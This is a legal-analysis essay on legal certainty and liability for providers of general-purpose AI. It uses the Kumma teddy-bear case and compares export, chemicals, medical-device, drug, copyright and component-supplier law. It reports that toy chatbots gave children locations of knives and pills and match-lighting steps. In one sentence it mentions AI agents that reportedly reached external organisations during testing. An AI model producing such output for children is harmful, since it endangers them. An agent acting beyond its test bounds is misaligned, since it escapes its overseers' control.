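# Legal certainty and provider liability in the regulation of general-purpose AI and AGI

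## What legal certainty and provider liability require

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, such as drafting a contract, debugging a program and making up a bedtime story. Its provider is the company that develops it and supplies it under its own name. Anyone who regulates providers has to ensure both legal certainty and provider liability. Legal certainty requires law to be clear and foreseeable enough for people to know their duties and the consequences of a breach. Provider liability means that the company is legally responsible to a public authority or to the person harmed for what goes wrong.

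For most products, legislators meet both demands by starting from the product's intended use. A ladder maker knows that people will climb its ladders, can test for that, and can expect to be held liable if a rung snaps. A general-purpose model has no single intended use to start from. The European Union has nonetheless placed duties on the providers of these models in the AI Act, its main statute on artificial intelligence. In the United States, the same problem arises under consumer protection law, state statutes and private lawsuits.

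### The Kumma case

In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The researchers bought four toys with built-in chatbots and were able to fully test three. One was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the toymaker FoloToy. Its default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, though the owner could pick another through a web page. When the researchers asked the default model where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, it gave likely places for all of them. For knives, it suggested a kitchen drawer or a block on the countertop, with advice to ask an adult. When they switched the bear to a model from the French company Mistral, it gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. AFP reported that other conversations, some lasting up to an hour, included graphic sexual material.

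Nobody was harmed in these tests, but suppose a five-year-old had followed the instructions and set fire to a bedroom. FoloToy sold the bear and chose its default settings, but did not train the model that produced the instructions. OpenAI bars children under 13 from using its models, and its usage policies require companies that build on them to "keep minors safe", but the match instructions came from Mistral's model. Mistral had supplied a model for general use and may not have known about the bear. Somebody, perhaps a parent, had changed the setting. Each party could blame another, and a lawyer advising any of them before the fire would have struggled to identify the duty that the client was about to breach.

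OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). OpenAI was enforcing its own terms of business, not a statute. AFP found that the bear was soon running on a chatbot from Coze, a platform of the Chinese company ByteDance. In March 2026, two US senators urged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to investigate whether Mattel and other toymakers were marketing unsuitable toys unfairly and deceptively, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children from Risky, Age-Inappropriate AI Toys* (2026). PIRG meanwhile continued to focus on the model companies, warning that toymakers can still ship children's products that use models meant only for adults, Futurism reported.

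The legal analysis would have been simpler ten years earlier. Mattel's Hello Barbie, a talking doll from 2015, picked its replies from thousands of lines that writers had scripted, so an inspector could have read them all. Kumma has no such list, and Murray and colleagues found that the new toys sometimes gave different answers to the same question. They also found large differences between toys. A stuffed rocket from Curio, a company that names OpenAI among the firms that may receive a child's data, deflected most of the dangerous questions. This suggests that the toymaker's own safeguards matter a good deal, although the researchers could not establish which model Curio was using.

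### How courts define legal certainty

Legal certainty is a general principle of EU law, and courts can strike down legislation that breaches it. In *Förster*, a case about student grants, the Court of Justice of the European Union required rules to be "clear, precise and predictable in their effects", above all where they may hurt individuals. The principle also covers how law changes. British companies that had paid tax under a mistake of law once had six years from discovering the mistake to claim the money back. In September 2003 the UK government announced that the six years would instead run from the date of payment, and in June 2004 Parliament made the change with effect from the day of the announcement. In *Test Claimants in the Franked Investment Income Group Litigation* (2013), the Court accepted that the shorter period was reasonable in itself but found a breach of legal certainty,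 because Parliament had taken away a right without notice and without a transition in which claimants could prepare. It made no difference that a lower court had recognised that right only recently.

Such language sounds stricter than it is. The classic account of its limits comes from the European Court of Human Rights in *Sunday Times v United Kingdom* (1979). The newspaper had prepared an article about thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, while families were negotiating compensation with the company Distillers. British courts banned publication as contempt of court, and the newspaper argued that the law of contempt was too vague to count as law. The European Court required that people be able to find out which legal rules apply to their case, and that the rules be precise enough for them to foresee the consequences of their actions to a reasonable degree, with advice if necessary.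 It did not require absolute certainty, because "experience shows this to be unattainable" and pursuing it can make law too rigid to keep pace with events.

The Strasbourg court applied the standard leniently in this case. It held the law foreseeable enough even though the senior British judges had relied on different principles to reach the same ban, and an official committee had described the litigation as a good illustration of how uncertain the law was. The court ruled against the United Kingdom on the separate ground that the ban was not necessary in a democratic society. It also confirmed that unwritten, judge-made law can satisfy the test, which matters for AI because much of the law on compensation in common-law countries is judge-made.

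In *Rosneft* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld vague wording in rules whose breach could carry criminal penalties. Rosneft, a Russian oil company, had challenged EU sanctions on the oil trade. The sanctions covered projects in "waters deeper than 150 metres", without specifying the point from which to measure, and projects in "shale", a word on whose scope, Rosneft argued, even geologists disagree. The Court reasoned that general terms leave some borderline cases unclear, and that this is tolerable if a provision is clear enough in the large majority of cases. Businesses can take legal advice, and courts may clarify the terms later if the clarification is itself reasonably foreseeable. Governments may set criminal penalties for breaches even before courts have clarified the terms.

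For a company that has to comply, official guidance reduces uncertainty only to the extent that courts later agree with it. In the same judgment, the Court rejected the European Commission's reading of the sanctions' restrictions on "financial assistance". The Commission, citing its own guidance note, had argued that the term included the mere processing of payments by banks. A bank that had followed this reading would have asked for permissions it did not need.

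American courts reach a similar position through the constitutional vagueness doctrine. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc* (1982) concerned an Illinois village that required shops to hold a licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The Flipside, a record shop that also sold pipes, clips and rolling papers, sued before the village had enforced the ordinance. The justices repeated that vague laws can trap people who had no fair warning and can hand policy decisions to police officers, judges and juries. But they applied a looser test to economic regulation, because businesses have to plan carefully, can be expected to read the relevant law first, and can often ask the authorities what it means. Flipside's owner had asked, and the village's attorney had advised him to clear one section of the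 shop. A challenge to such a law as a whole succeeds only if the law is vague in every application, which Flipside could not show.

In *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, Rice describes the resulting scheme as a set of blunt categories, in which criminal statutes and laws that may inhibit constitutional rights receive stricter review than civil and economic laws. An AI statute could receive either kind of review. A duty to keep records looks like ordinary economic regulation, but a limit on the text a model may produce might raise free-speech objections and so receive stricter review.

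These judgments establish when a law is so unclear, or changes so abruptly, that a court will refuse to apply it. A statute can easily meet this minimum standard and still leave a provider unsure of most of its obligations.

### Public and civil liability

A provider can face public or civil liability. Public liability is liability to the state. A regulator or prosecutor can fine the provider, order it to change a product or recall the product from the market. A breach of duty is enough, even if nobody was harmed. Civil liability is a duty to compensate the person who was harmed, and that person normally starts the process by suing. In the Kumma example, a regulator could have acted on PIRG's test results alone if a legal duty covered them, but a civil claim would have been possible only after the fire.

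Europe has moved further on public enforcement than on civil liability. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, says in an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that the Commission sent companies questions about their safety practices about three weeks later. On civil liability, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. Several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, now see gaps in the law after incidents in which AI agents reportedly reached external organisations during testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has maintained that the AI Act is sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents.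 She and the members are partly talking about different things, because even strong powers to fine a provider do not by themselves compensate victims.

Civil liability comes in two basic forms. Under fault-based liability, a company pays for harm caused by its lack of reasonable care. The family in the example would have to show what a careful toymaker or model provider would have done differently, and that this would have prevented the fire. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was, so the family would have to prove the harm and its cause, but not that the company was careless. Fault-based liability leaves a provider uncertain about how much care is enough. Strict liability removes that uncertainty, but the provider doesn't know how much it will have to pay.

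### Intended purpose, and what generality does to it

Product safety law mostly rests on a product's intended purpose, which is the use the provider states for it. Once regulators know the use, they know roughly who the users are, what they will do with the product and how it might hurt them, and can write requirements to match. For example, Murray and colleagues cite the American limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's toys. Legislators can set such a limit because they know that small children put toys in their mouths. Manufacturers also rely on the intended purpose to decide what to test and what to warn about. It also helps divide responsibility between provider and buyer, since a buyer who uses the product for something quite different takes on more of the risk.

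The AI Act adopted this concept, and its heaviest duties fall on AI systems for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* collects practising lawyers' doubts about how the concept applies to a chatbot with no particular use. A provider can argue that allowing a use is different from intending it, but a regulator can reply that a provider who lists recruitment among the acceptable uses has plainly accepted it as a function. Some providers have responded by forbidding high-risk uses in their licence terms. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry calls the provisions on changing a system's purpose a "massive time bomb". If Microsoft banned the use of its assistant Copilot for sorting job applications and an employee somewhere did it anyway, the employer might have changed the system's purpose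 and unknowingly become the provider of a high-risk system, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The intended purpose of a general-purpose model depends almost entirely on the provider's description, whereas a ladder's is clear from its shape. The model's provider can therefore shift legal risk to its customers by editing a document, without changing the product. For example, OpenAI banned users under 13 while FoloToy sold a teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's model.

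In *Hoffman Estates*, the U.S. Supreme Court dealt with this difficulty for simpler objects. It read "designed for use" as covering at least those items whose physical features made them mainly drug equipment, such as clips for holding a cannabis cigarette. "Marketed for use" depended on what the shopkeeper deliberately did, such as displaying pipes beside magazines about drugs. The ordinance could therefore cover an ordinary pipe or not, depending on where the shop displayed it. The marketing test carries over to AI fairly well, since a company that sells a chatbot inside a teddy bear is clearly marketing it for children. The design test does not, because none of GPT-4o's features indicate that it was designed for children or any other particular group.

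General-purpose AI is also easily confused with artificial general intelligence (AGI) because both terms contain the word "general". The AI Act already defines general-purpose AI models and imposes duties on their providers. AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, has no settled legal definition. A model needs only to handle a wide range of tasks to count as general-purpose, even if it does many of them worse than a person would. AGI requires a certain level of performance as well, so a legislator who tied duties to it would have to decide which tasks count and which people to compare the AI with. Without those decisions, a provider could not tell when its duties began, even with good advice.

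### Five questions for a provider

A practical test of legal certainty asks whether a provider can answer these questions before it releases a model:

1. Does the law cover my model?
2. Am I the responsible party?
3. What must I do?
4. What do I pay if harm follows?
5. How will I learn that the answers have changed?

The case law suggests how good the answers have to be. Under *Sunday Times*, it is enough that people can foresee a law's consequences to a reasonable degree, with professional advice if necessary. Under *Rosneft*, a law should be clear in the large majority of cases, with doubt only in borderline ones. The fifth question reflects the point in *Test Claimants* that people can adapt to a new rule if they get notice and time.

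The third question is perhaps the hardest to answer in the Kumma case. OpenAI itself instructed its customers to keep minors safe. If a statute imposed that duty on OpenAI in the same words, the company would still not know whether it had to vet every toymaker in advance, monitor their traffic, or only cut off an offender after a complaint. The fourth question is nearly as hard, because any of three or four companies might bear a share of the blame.

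A regime for general-purpose AI has to pass the five questions and also leave someone answerable for the harm. A statute that freed every provider from all claims would pass all five, because the answer to the fourth would always be "nothing". Paunio's *Beyond Predictability* distinguishes formal legal certainty, the predictability of legal decisions, from substantive legal certainty, their acceptability. Blanket immunity would give providers formal certainty but leave the burned child's family with very little substantive certainty.

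### Can the duties be clear at all?

Some writers doubt that any law aimed at general-purpose models can do this. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) make the most careful version of the argument in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. Systems built for one task, such as scoring loan applicants or screening tenants, share a set of risks, and regulators could write common duties around discrimination, notice and explanation. Evaluators could also test such a system on its intended task, within known limits, and others could repeat the result. A general-purpose model may write children's stories, legal briefs or software, and the risks of these uses have little in common. The uses share only technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. A legislator can define those features precisely, but they are often poor guides to harm,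 so the resulting law is "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

In terms of the five questions, this claim describes a trade-off between a clear duty that misses the danger and one that tracks the danger but is too open-ended for the provider to plan around. Wang and colleagues still support regulation, but they would aim it mostly at particular uses and their effects. Under that approach, FoloToy's bear is easy to regulate as a toy, but the company behind the model still has only limited duties.

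The opposing view is that legislators have always used vague terms, and companies have complied with them by taking advice, asking regulators and watching the courts. If criminal penalties can rest on a term as loose as "shale", the law should be able to require a large, well-advised AI company to manage serious risks. If companies could wait for complete clarity before complying, they would also have an incentive to find new ambiguities. And some duties concern the provider's own conduct, such as documenting the model, testing it, answering a regulator's questions and acting on reports of misuse. A provider can meet these duties without knowing in advance what each customer will build.

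This second view is more convincing on whether such laws are valid. It is less clear whether they would work, because courts tolerate vague terms when many cases are easy and clarification comes in time to be useful. Many cases were easy under the oil sanctions, since most exporters knew whether they were drilling in deep water. But when customers can put a model to any use, most cases may be doubtful. Clarification can also come too late. The Court of Justice did not settle the meaning of "financial assistance" in a July 2014 regulation until March 2017, whereas FoloToy switched its talking bear to another company's chatbot shortly after OpenAI cut the company off.

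## How other fields regulate products with no fixed use

Legislators and judges dealt with products of many uses long before general-purpose AI. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, use the knife as an example. People use knives to cook, perform surgery and cut paths through jungle, and sometimes to kill. Different rules cover these different uses. Many governments restrict the carrying of certain blades in public, airports keep them out of aircraft cabins, hospitals count surgical instruments after an operation, and courts deal with people who hurt others. Almost all of these rules bind the person who holds the knife, and the manufacturer faces little legal risk.

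Coglianese and Crum want a similar mixture for AI, emphasizing duties to manage risk like those that already apply to food and chemical plants. But they think general-purpose models are far more versatile than even a Swiss army knife, because nobody can list their uses in advance. They also point out that developers can observe many of these uses. Unlike a knife maker, a company that runs a model on its own servers can often find out what its customers are doing. This makes it harder to justify exempting the developer, so the more useful precedents are those that regulate someone further up the supply chain than the user.

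### Export controls: a list and a catch-all

In export control law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) defines dual-use items as goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Read literally, this definition covers lorries, laptops and probably every general-purpose AI model, but it creates hardly any duties by itself. An exporter needs a licence only if the item is on a list, or if particular facts about its end use come to light.

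The list in Annex I to the regulation describes items by technical properties, such as the precision of a machine tool, so an engineer can usually tell whether a product is on it. The European Commission updates the list in line with what governments agree in international export control groups, and publishes each update in all the EU's official languages.

Everything else is subject to a catch-all. An exporter of an unlisted item needs a licence once the national authority has told it that the item may be destined, even in part, for any of these uses:

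- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can carry them
- military use in a country under an arms embargo
- parts for military goods that someone exported illegally

An exporter that already knows of such a use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds to suspect such a use. The Czech Republic has done so, according to a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), so an exporter's duties depend partly on the country it ships from.

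In 2003 a German trader shipped about 22 tonnes of aluminium tubes bound for North Korea. Such tubes have many civilian uses, but these fitted the casings of centrifuges for enriching uranium. Officials stopped the cargo in Egypt, and a German court later sent the trader to prison. Catch-all controls exist for cases like this, where an ordinary product becomes dangerous because of who wants it. The trader could hardly plead uncertainty, since the German export authorities had refused permission before he shipped the tubes.

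This arrangement serves legal certainty well. Exporters may treat unlisted products as free to ship until they receive a letter or learn of a specific danger. Even then, they can report the danger and wait for a decision instead of judging for themselves whether it is serious enough. In the Kumma case, PIRG's test results would have given OpenAI the relevant knowledge. Under an export-style regime, the company would have had to notify a public authority instead of deciding alone whether to cut FoloToy off.

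If a duty depends on what a company knows, the company can avoid it by choosing not to find out. EU legislators tried to deal with this for surveillance technology by basing the duty to notify on what the exporter's own checks on the sale have revealed. If all member states agree that a certain type of sale needs a licence, the Commission also publishes the items concerned and, where appropriate, the destinations, so that other exporters can learn of a danger that at first only one company had been warned about.

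The comparison with AI fails because of timing. An export has a recipient, a destination and a moment at which customs officers can stop it. A chatbot provider may have millions of customers, and a dangerous use can begin long after a customer signs up. The regulation already counts making software available online to people outside the EU as an export. But if a provider publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can download them, so there is no recipient to check and a later warning from the authority comes too late to stop the release.

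### Chemicals: quantity and registered use

A solvent may end up in paint, glue or a pharmaceutical plant. REACH (2006), the EU's main chemicals regulation, ties a company's duties to how much of a substance it supplies and how its customers use it.

With some exceptions, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency before selling it. The company must provide more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. From 10 tonnes, it must also write a chemical safety report. If the substance is hazardous, the report must describe, for each "identified use", the conditions for handling it safely, such as ventilation, gloves or a limit on exposure time. The supplier passes these conditions to its customers with the safety data sheet.

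A customer with a different use can ask the supplier to assess it, change its own process to fit the sheet, or find another supplier. If it goes ahead without doing any of these, it generally has to write its own safety report and inform the Agency. The duty to assess the risk passes to the company that goes outside the registered uses, and both sides can tell from the paperwork when this has happened.

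Under such a scheme, FoloToy would have a reason to tell the model's provider that it was building a toy bear for children. The provider could then assess that use or refuse to support it. If FoloToy went ahead anyway, it would have to do the safety assessment itself. This answers "Am I the responsible party?" much better than OpenAI's terms of business did.

REACH also contains closed lists of permitted uses for some dangerous substances, and the legality of a plainly lawful product can become doubtful when its use changes. In Finnish Lapland, the authorities wanted to lay old telephone poles under the duckboards of a hiking trail, and a conservation group objected. The poles contained a preservative made with copper, chromium and arsenic, which is lawful only in wood for certain purposes, including telephone poles and bridges. In 2013 the Court of Justice held that the list was exhaustive,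 but it left the Finnish court to decide whether the duckboards came under one of the listed purposes.

Tonnage thresholds are easier to apply because a company can weigh what it sells. They are also somewhat related to danger, since larger volumes usually mean that more people come into contact with a substance. The EU's user threshold for large online platforms works similarly. Training compute is a poorer measure of exposure, since a model trained with a lot of computing power may have few users.

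Registration by use would be much harder to transfer to AI. A chemical is equally toxic in paint and in glue, so one set of tests serves many uses, and industry handles it in a limited number of ways. A model's hazards, however, change with the instructions people give it. Less information also passes along the supply chain. Wang and colleagues note that a company can fine-tune a model (train it further for its own needs) without knowing how the original developer built it, and that the developer may not know what the fine-tuning is for. Chemical customers have a reason to contact their suppliers because they need safety data, but someone who modifies a published model may have no reason to contact its developer. Providers could also register uses as broad as "answering questions", which would make the registrations uninformative.

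### Medical software: the maker's stated purpose

Medical device law relies on intended purpose more than almost any other field. Its regulators have had to deal with general-purpose software for years, and they exclude it from the device rules. Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, software is a medical device only if its maker specifically intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. Recital 19, which Fieldfisher's *Update on e-health* quotes, excludes "software for general purposes, even when used in a healthcare setting". For example, a word processor does not become a medical device when a hospital uses it to write patient letters.

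The leading judgment on the boundary is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), known as *Snitem*. Snitem, a French trade association, and Philips France challenged a French rule that made national certification compulsory for software that helps doctors prescribe medicines. They argued that some of this software already had a CE marking as a medical device, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, and that France could not demand a second approval.

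The Court agreed that some of the software was a medical device. Software qualifies only if its maker has given it a medical purpose, and use in a medical setting is not enough. A program meets that test if it compares a patient's data with the drug a doctor has in mind and warns of interactions or excessive doses, but not if it only stores records or displays the name of a cheaper generic drug. It made no difference that the prescribing software never acted on anyone's body. Where a package contains several modules, only the medical ones need the marking, and EU guidance that the Court cited makes the manufacturer responsible for identifying the boundaries of each module.

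This gives software companies a good deal of certainty, because they can decide before release which regime they want to be under and write their labels and advertising to match. Once a prescribing function has its CE marking, the company can sell it across the EU without a further certificate for that function. The Court had taken the same approach to hardware in 2012, when the company Brain Products tried to stop a competitor from selling equipment that recorded brain signals but had no CE marking. The Court held that equipment was not a medical device if its maker did not intend it for medical use, even though doctors might find such recordings useful.

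But under the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised 2025), the risk of harm to patients is not a criterion for whether software counts as a medical device. (The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers use it to classify their products.) A small company that sells a dose calculator therefore needs clinical evidence for its claims, while the maker of a chatbot that gives the same advice to far more people may need none if it leaves medical uses out of the product description.

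A product's intended purpose includes what the company says in promotional material as well as on the label, so a provider that advertises its chatbot's skill at interpreting blood tests cannot avoid medical device regulation with a disclaimer in the small print. But a provider that never mentions medicine can be confident that the regulation does not apply to it, whatever its users ask.

The treatment of modules is the hardest part to apply to AI. A manufacturer could distinguish the French prescribing software's dose-checking function from its other functions. A chatbot uses the same network to answer questions about cooking and blood thinners. Its provider could build a separate health product or filter out medical questions, but could not mark off a medical module inside the model.

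### Psychoactive drugs: definition by effect

Sellers of new recreational drugs exploited the idea of intended purpose by labelling packets "plant food" or "not for human consumption". Lists of banned substances did not stop them either, because a chemist could alter a banned molecule slightly and sell the result legally. The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 therefore defines psychoactive substances by their effect, covering any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system.

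Coffee and beer are psychoactive too, so Parliament had to exempt caffeine, alcohol, tobacco, food, medicinal products and drugs that were already controlled. Supplying any other psychoactive substance is a crime if the seller knows that the buyer will probably take it for its effects, or is reckless about this. The maximum sentence is seven years.

The definition had been written to avoid depending on a product's purpose, but an exemption for medicinal products soon made purpose relevant again in cases about nitrous oxide. Dentists use the gas as an anaesthetic, cooks use it to whip cream, and other people inhale it from balloons for a short high. In August 2017 two prosecutions over its supply collapsed after expert evidence that it was a medicinal product and therefore exempt. For a few weeks it was unclear whether selling it for balloons was a crime. Later that year the Court of Appeal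 settled the point in *R v Chapman*, holding that the exemption did not cover the canisters in question because nobody had made or sold them for medical use.

It took longer to settle whether the Act covered substances that act on the brain only indirectly. In 2016 the government's drug advisers concluded that it did not, and that poppers, liquids people sniff for a brief rush, were therefore outside it. In *R v Rochester* (2018), another nitrous oxide case, the Court of Appeal held that indirect effects count, which undermined that advice. Shopkeepers who had relied on the advice were in the same position as a bank relying on the Commission's guidance in *Rosneft*. In 2023 the government added nitrous oxide by name to the ordinary list of controlled drugs.

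The Act had some success. In 2018 the Home Office reported that more than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling the drugs, so most sellers evidently understood that the law covered them. A definition based on a product's effect is hard to evade by relabelling, and it can be clear enough in central cases, but the British courts needed two appeals to work out what the Act's definition meant in marginal ones.

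Any law that defined AGI by what a system can do would have the same structure, but it would be harder to apply. A pharmacologist's test of a powder remains valid after the sale, but a test of a model may not, because users can bring out new abilities with better instructions or by connecting the model to other software, and the provider may update it the following week. Such a definition can also be too broad. A law on software that can influence how people think would cover news sites and video games until legislators exempted them, and its clarity would then depend on how well they drafted the exemptions.

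### Copying technology: the seller's intent

For four decades, American courts have been deciding when copyright law makes a company responsible for what its customers do with a versatile product. In *Sony v Universal* (1984), two film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because people were using it to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court borrowed a doctrine from patent law, under which a seller of ordinary goods is not responsible for a buyer's infringement if the goods have substantial lawful uses. The Court held that recording a programme to watch later was lawful, so Sony was not liable.

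*U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), by the law professor Tyler Ochoa, recounts that the justices first voted five to four against Sony, and that the result changed only after Justice O'Connor had second thoughts and the Court heard the case again. By then Americans had bought about 10 million video recorders, compared with 800,000 at the time of the trial. Ochoa also points out that the majority worded its test in three different ways in three consecutive sentences. The wording matters to providers because "widely used" for lawful purposes is a much stricter condition than merely "capable" of lawful use.

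*Grokster* (2005) concerned file-sharing software that had lawful uses but that people mostly used to copy music and films. A lower court thought that *Sony* protected it. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a company that sets out to promote infringement is liable even if its product has lawful uses. Grokster and a similar company had tried to attract former users of Napster, a service that had shut down after losing in court. They had not tried to filter out protected works, and their advertising revenue grew with use. The justices added that the lack of a filter would not have been enough by itself to make the companies liable.

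That left companies that neither encourage infringement nor do much to stop it. Between 2013 and 2014, the internet provider Cox received more than 163,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing music illegally. According to Ochoa, over that period it cut off 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Record companies sued, and a jury awarded them $1 billion.

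On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the verdict. As the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains, a company is now liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended the infringement. Knowing that particular customers are infringing is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing either that the company induced the infringement or that it tailored its service to it.

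For providers, the rule is about as clear as judge-made law gets. They must not promote infringement or sell something that has no other use. Copyright owners are worse off, and not only because they lost the verdict. In 1998 Congress offered internet companies a safe harbour from copyright claims if they met certain conditions, including adopting a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, objected that internet providers now have no realistic prospect of liability whatever they know about their users, and so have little reason to meet those conditions.

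Ochoa's main criticism applies equally to AI. Sony sold a machine and never dealt with the buyer again, so it could not know which buyers would misuse it. Cox had a continuing relationship with each subscriber and knew which accounts the notices concerned. Most large AI providers are in Cox's position. EU export law requires a company that knows of a dangerous use to report it, but *Cox* does not require a company that knows of infringement to act.

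The *Cox* decision has already changed AI litigation. After the ruling, *The New York Times* and other publishers dropped their claim that OpenAI materially contributed to copying by ChatGPT's users. In August 2026 Judge Stein dismissed that claim for good and refused to let the *Times* and the *Daily News* add new theories of contributory liability against Microsoft, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal, in their case against the image generator Midjourney, argue that *Cox* still permits claims that a company deliberately promoted infringement.

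An early ruling suggests that it remains uncertain whether courts will assess a whole product or one part of it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes *Nazemian v NVIDIA*, in which authors sued over a toolkit for building language models. NVIDIA compared the toolkit to Cox's internet service. The plaintiffs focused on particular scripts in the toolkit, which allegedly only downloaded and prepared a dataset containing pirated books. The judge allowed the claim to proceed, accepting for the moment that the scripts had no lawful use. As with the modules in *Snitem*, the answer depended on whether the court considered the parts separately.

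In the other case, a photographer had sent Twitter more than 100 notices about his pictures and alleged that the company ignored them all. The judge let the claims continue, distinguishing the case from that of Cox, which had at least sent warnings. The ruling is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's view that a mere failure to act does not prove intent, and a higher court may well disagree with it. Both rulings came before any trial, when judges must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

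The doctrine covers only some of the claims a model provider might face. A video recorder copies what its owner chooses, whereas a model generates the text or picture itself, so a copyright owner can argue that the provider infringes directly. *Cox* does not protect against that claim. The doctrine also assumes that a customer has broken the law. If a five-year-old follows a toy's instructions for lighting a match, the provider has not helped anyone break the law, and the question is whether the product was safe. Courts can also defend tolerating known misuse for the sake of open technology more easily when a copyright owner loses a licence fee than when a child is burned.

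### Components and raw materials: the supplier's place in the chain

American product liability law has a rule that model providers would probably like applied to them. A company that supplies a component or raw material is generally not liable for a dangerous finished product if the component itself was sound. It becomes liable if the component was defective, or if the company took a substantial part in integrating it into the product's design and that integration made the product defective. The rule exists because a maker of screws or plastic cannot become an expert on everything its customers build, and the manufacturer of the finished product is usually better placed to test it.

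The best-known test of the rule involved jaw implants containing Teflon. A small Texas company, Vitek, made the implants in the 1980s, and surgeons put them into thousands of patients. Chewing broke the implants down, and the body's reaction to the fragments destroyed bone. After Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont had told Vitek's founder that it made no medical grade of Teflon and that he would have to judge its safety himself.

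DuPont won almost every case. The courts held that Teflon was not defective as a raw material, since it worked well in many other products, and that Vitek was responsible for deciding whether it was suitable for a jaw implant. But the defence cost DuPont tens of millions of dollars, far more than it could have earned from selling Teflon to Vitek. In 1993 DuPont told manufacturers of permanent implants that it would stop supplying them. Other suppliers also withdrew or imposed restrictions, and makers of devices such as pacemakers and artificial blood vessels began to worry about running out of materials.

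DuPont had a high degree of legal certainty in one sense, because its lawyers could predict that it would win, but they could not predict how many lawsuits it would have to defend. For a supplier with small sales and large legal bills, a way to avoid a lawsuit was worth more than a reliable defence at the end of it.

Congress provided one in the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. A supplier of materials or components for implants can ask the court to dismiss it from a case at the start, before the expensive exchange of evidence. It stays in the case if it also made or sold the implant, or if what it delivered did not meet the contract or the agreed specifications. After a judgment, the court can bring the supplier back in if its negligence helped to cause the harm and either the manufacturer should not bear the whole cost or the patient is unlikely to recover it all. Congress excluded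 the silicone in gel-filled breast implants, which was then the subject of enormous litigation. (For some drugs and devices, federal law goes further and blocks certain state-law claims against the manufacturer itself.)

The Act preserved the supply of materials but did little for patients like Vitek's. They had a strong claim against a bankrupt company and a weak one against a solvent one, and the Act reinforced that division. The same could easily happen with AI. If a small toymaker is the only party liable for a chatbot's behaviour, a serious injury could bankrupt it, and the victim's family would recover little.

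Model providers usually have more control over how their product behaves in use than DuPont had with Teflon, which weakens the argument they could make that they too supply a versatile ingredient and the customer decides what to make with it. Teflon does nothing until someone shapes it, and its properties are fixed when it leaves the factory. Model providers train their models to respond in certain ways, decide which requests to refuse, and often generate every reply on their own servers. Some also help customers build products, which could count as taking a substantial part in the integration.

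It is also unclear what would make a model a non-defective component. The bear's instructions for lighting a match would have been harmless, even helpful, to an adult on a camping trip. If a court must consider the teddy bear to decide whether the model was defective, the component rule no longer separates the supplier's responsibility from the toymaker's.

### The precedents and the five questions

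The four regulatory schemes mostly set out what a company must do, and leave compensation to the general law. Under the two court doctrines, a company can tell fairly clearly when it will have to pay, but it gets little guidance on how to behave, apart from what to avoid.

| Legal device | Does the law cover my product? | Am I responsible? | What must I do? | What do I pay if harm follows? | How will I learn of changes? |
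|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export list and catch-all | Clear for listed items; for others, depends on end use and knowledge | Yes, as the exporter | Get a licence, or report and await a decision | Not answered; penalties only | Published updates and individual notices |
| REACH: tonnage and identified use | Mostly clear, from annual volume | Supplier for registered uses; customer for most others | Supply data, assess risks, pass on safe conditions | Not answered; penalties only | Published changes; the company tracks its own volumes |
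| Medical software: stated purpose | Clear; largely the maker's choice | Yes, as the manufacturer | Meet device requirements for the medical functions | Not answered | Revised guidance, which courts may not follow |
| Psychoactive substances: effect | Clear in central cases, doubtful at the edges | Anyone who supplies the substance | Avoid supplying it for its effects | Not answered; criminal penalties | Often only through appeals |
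| Copying technology: intent | Clear for most versatile products | Only if the company induced infringement or tailored its service to it | Avoid both; no duty to act on knowledge alone | Nothing for users' infringement without intent; potentially large damages with it | Through court rulings, sometimes abruptly |
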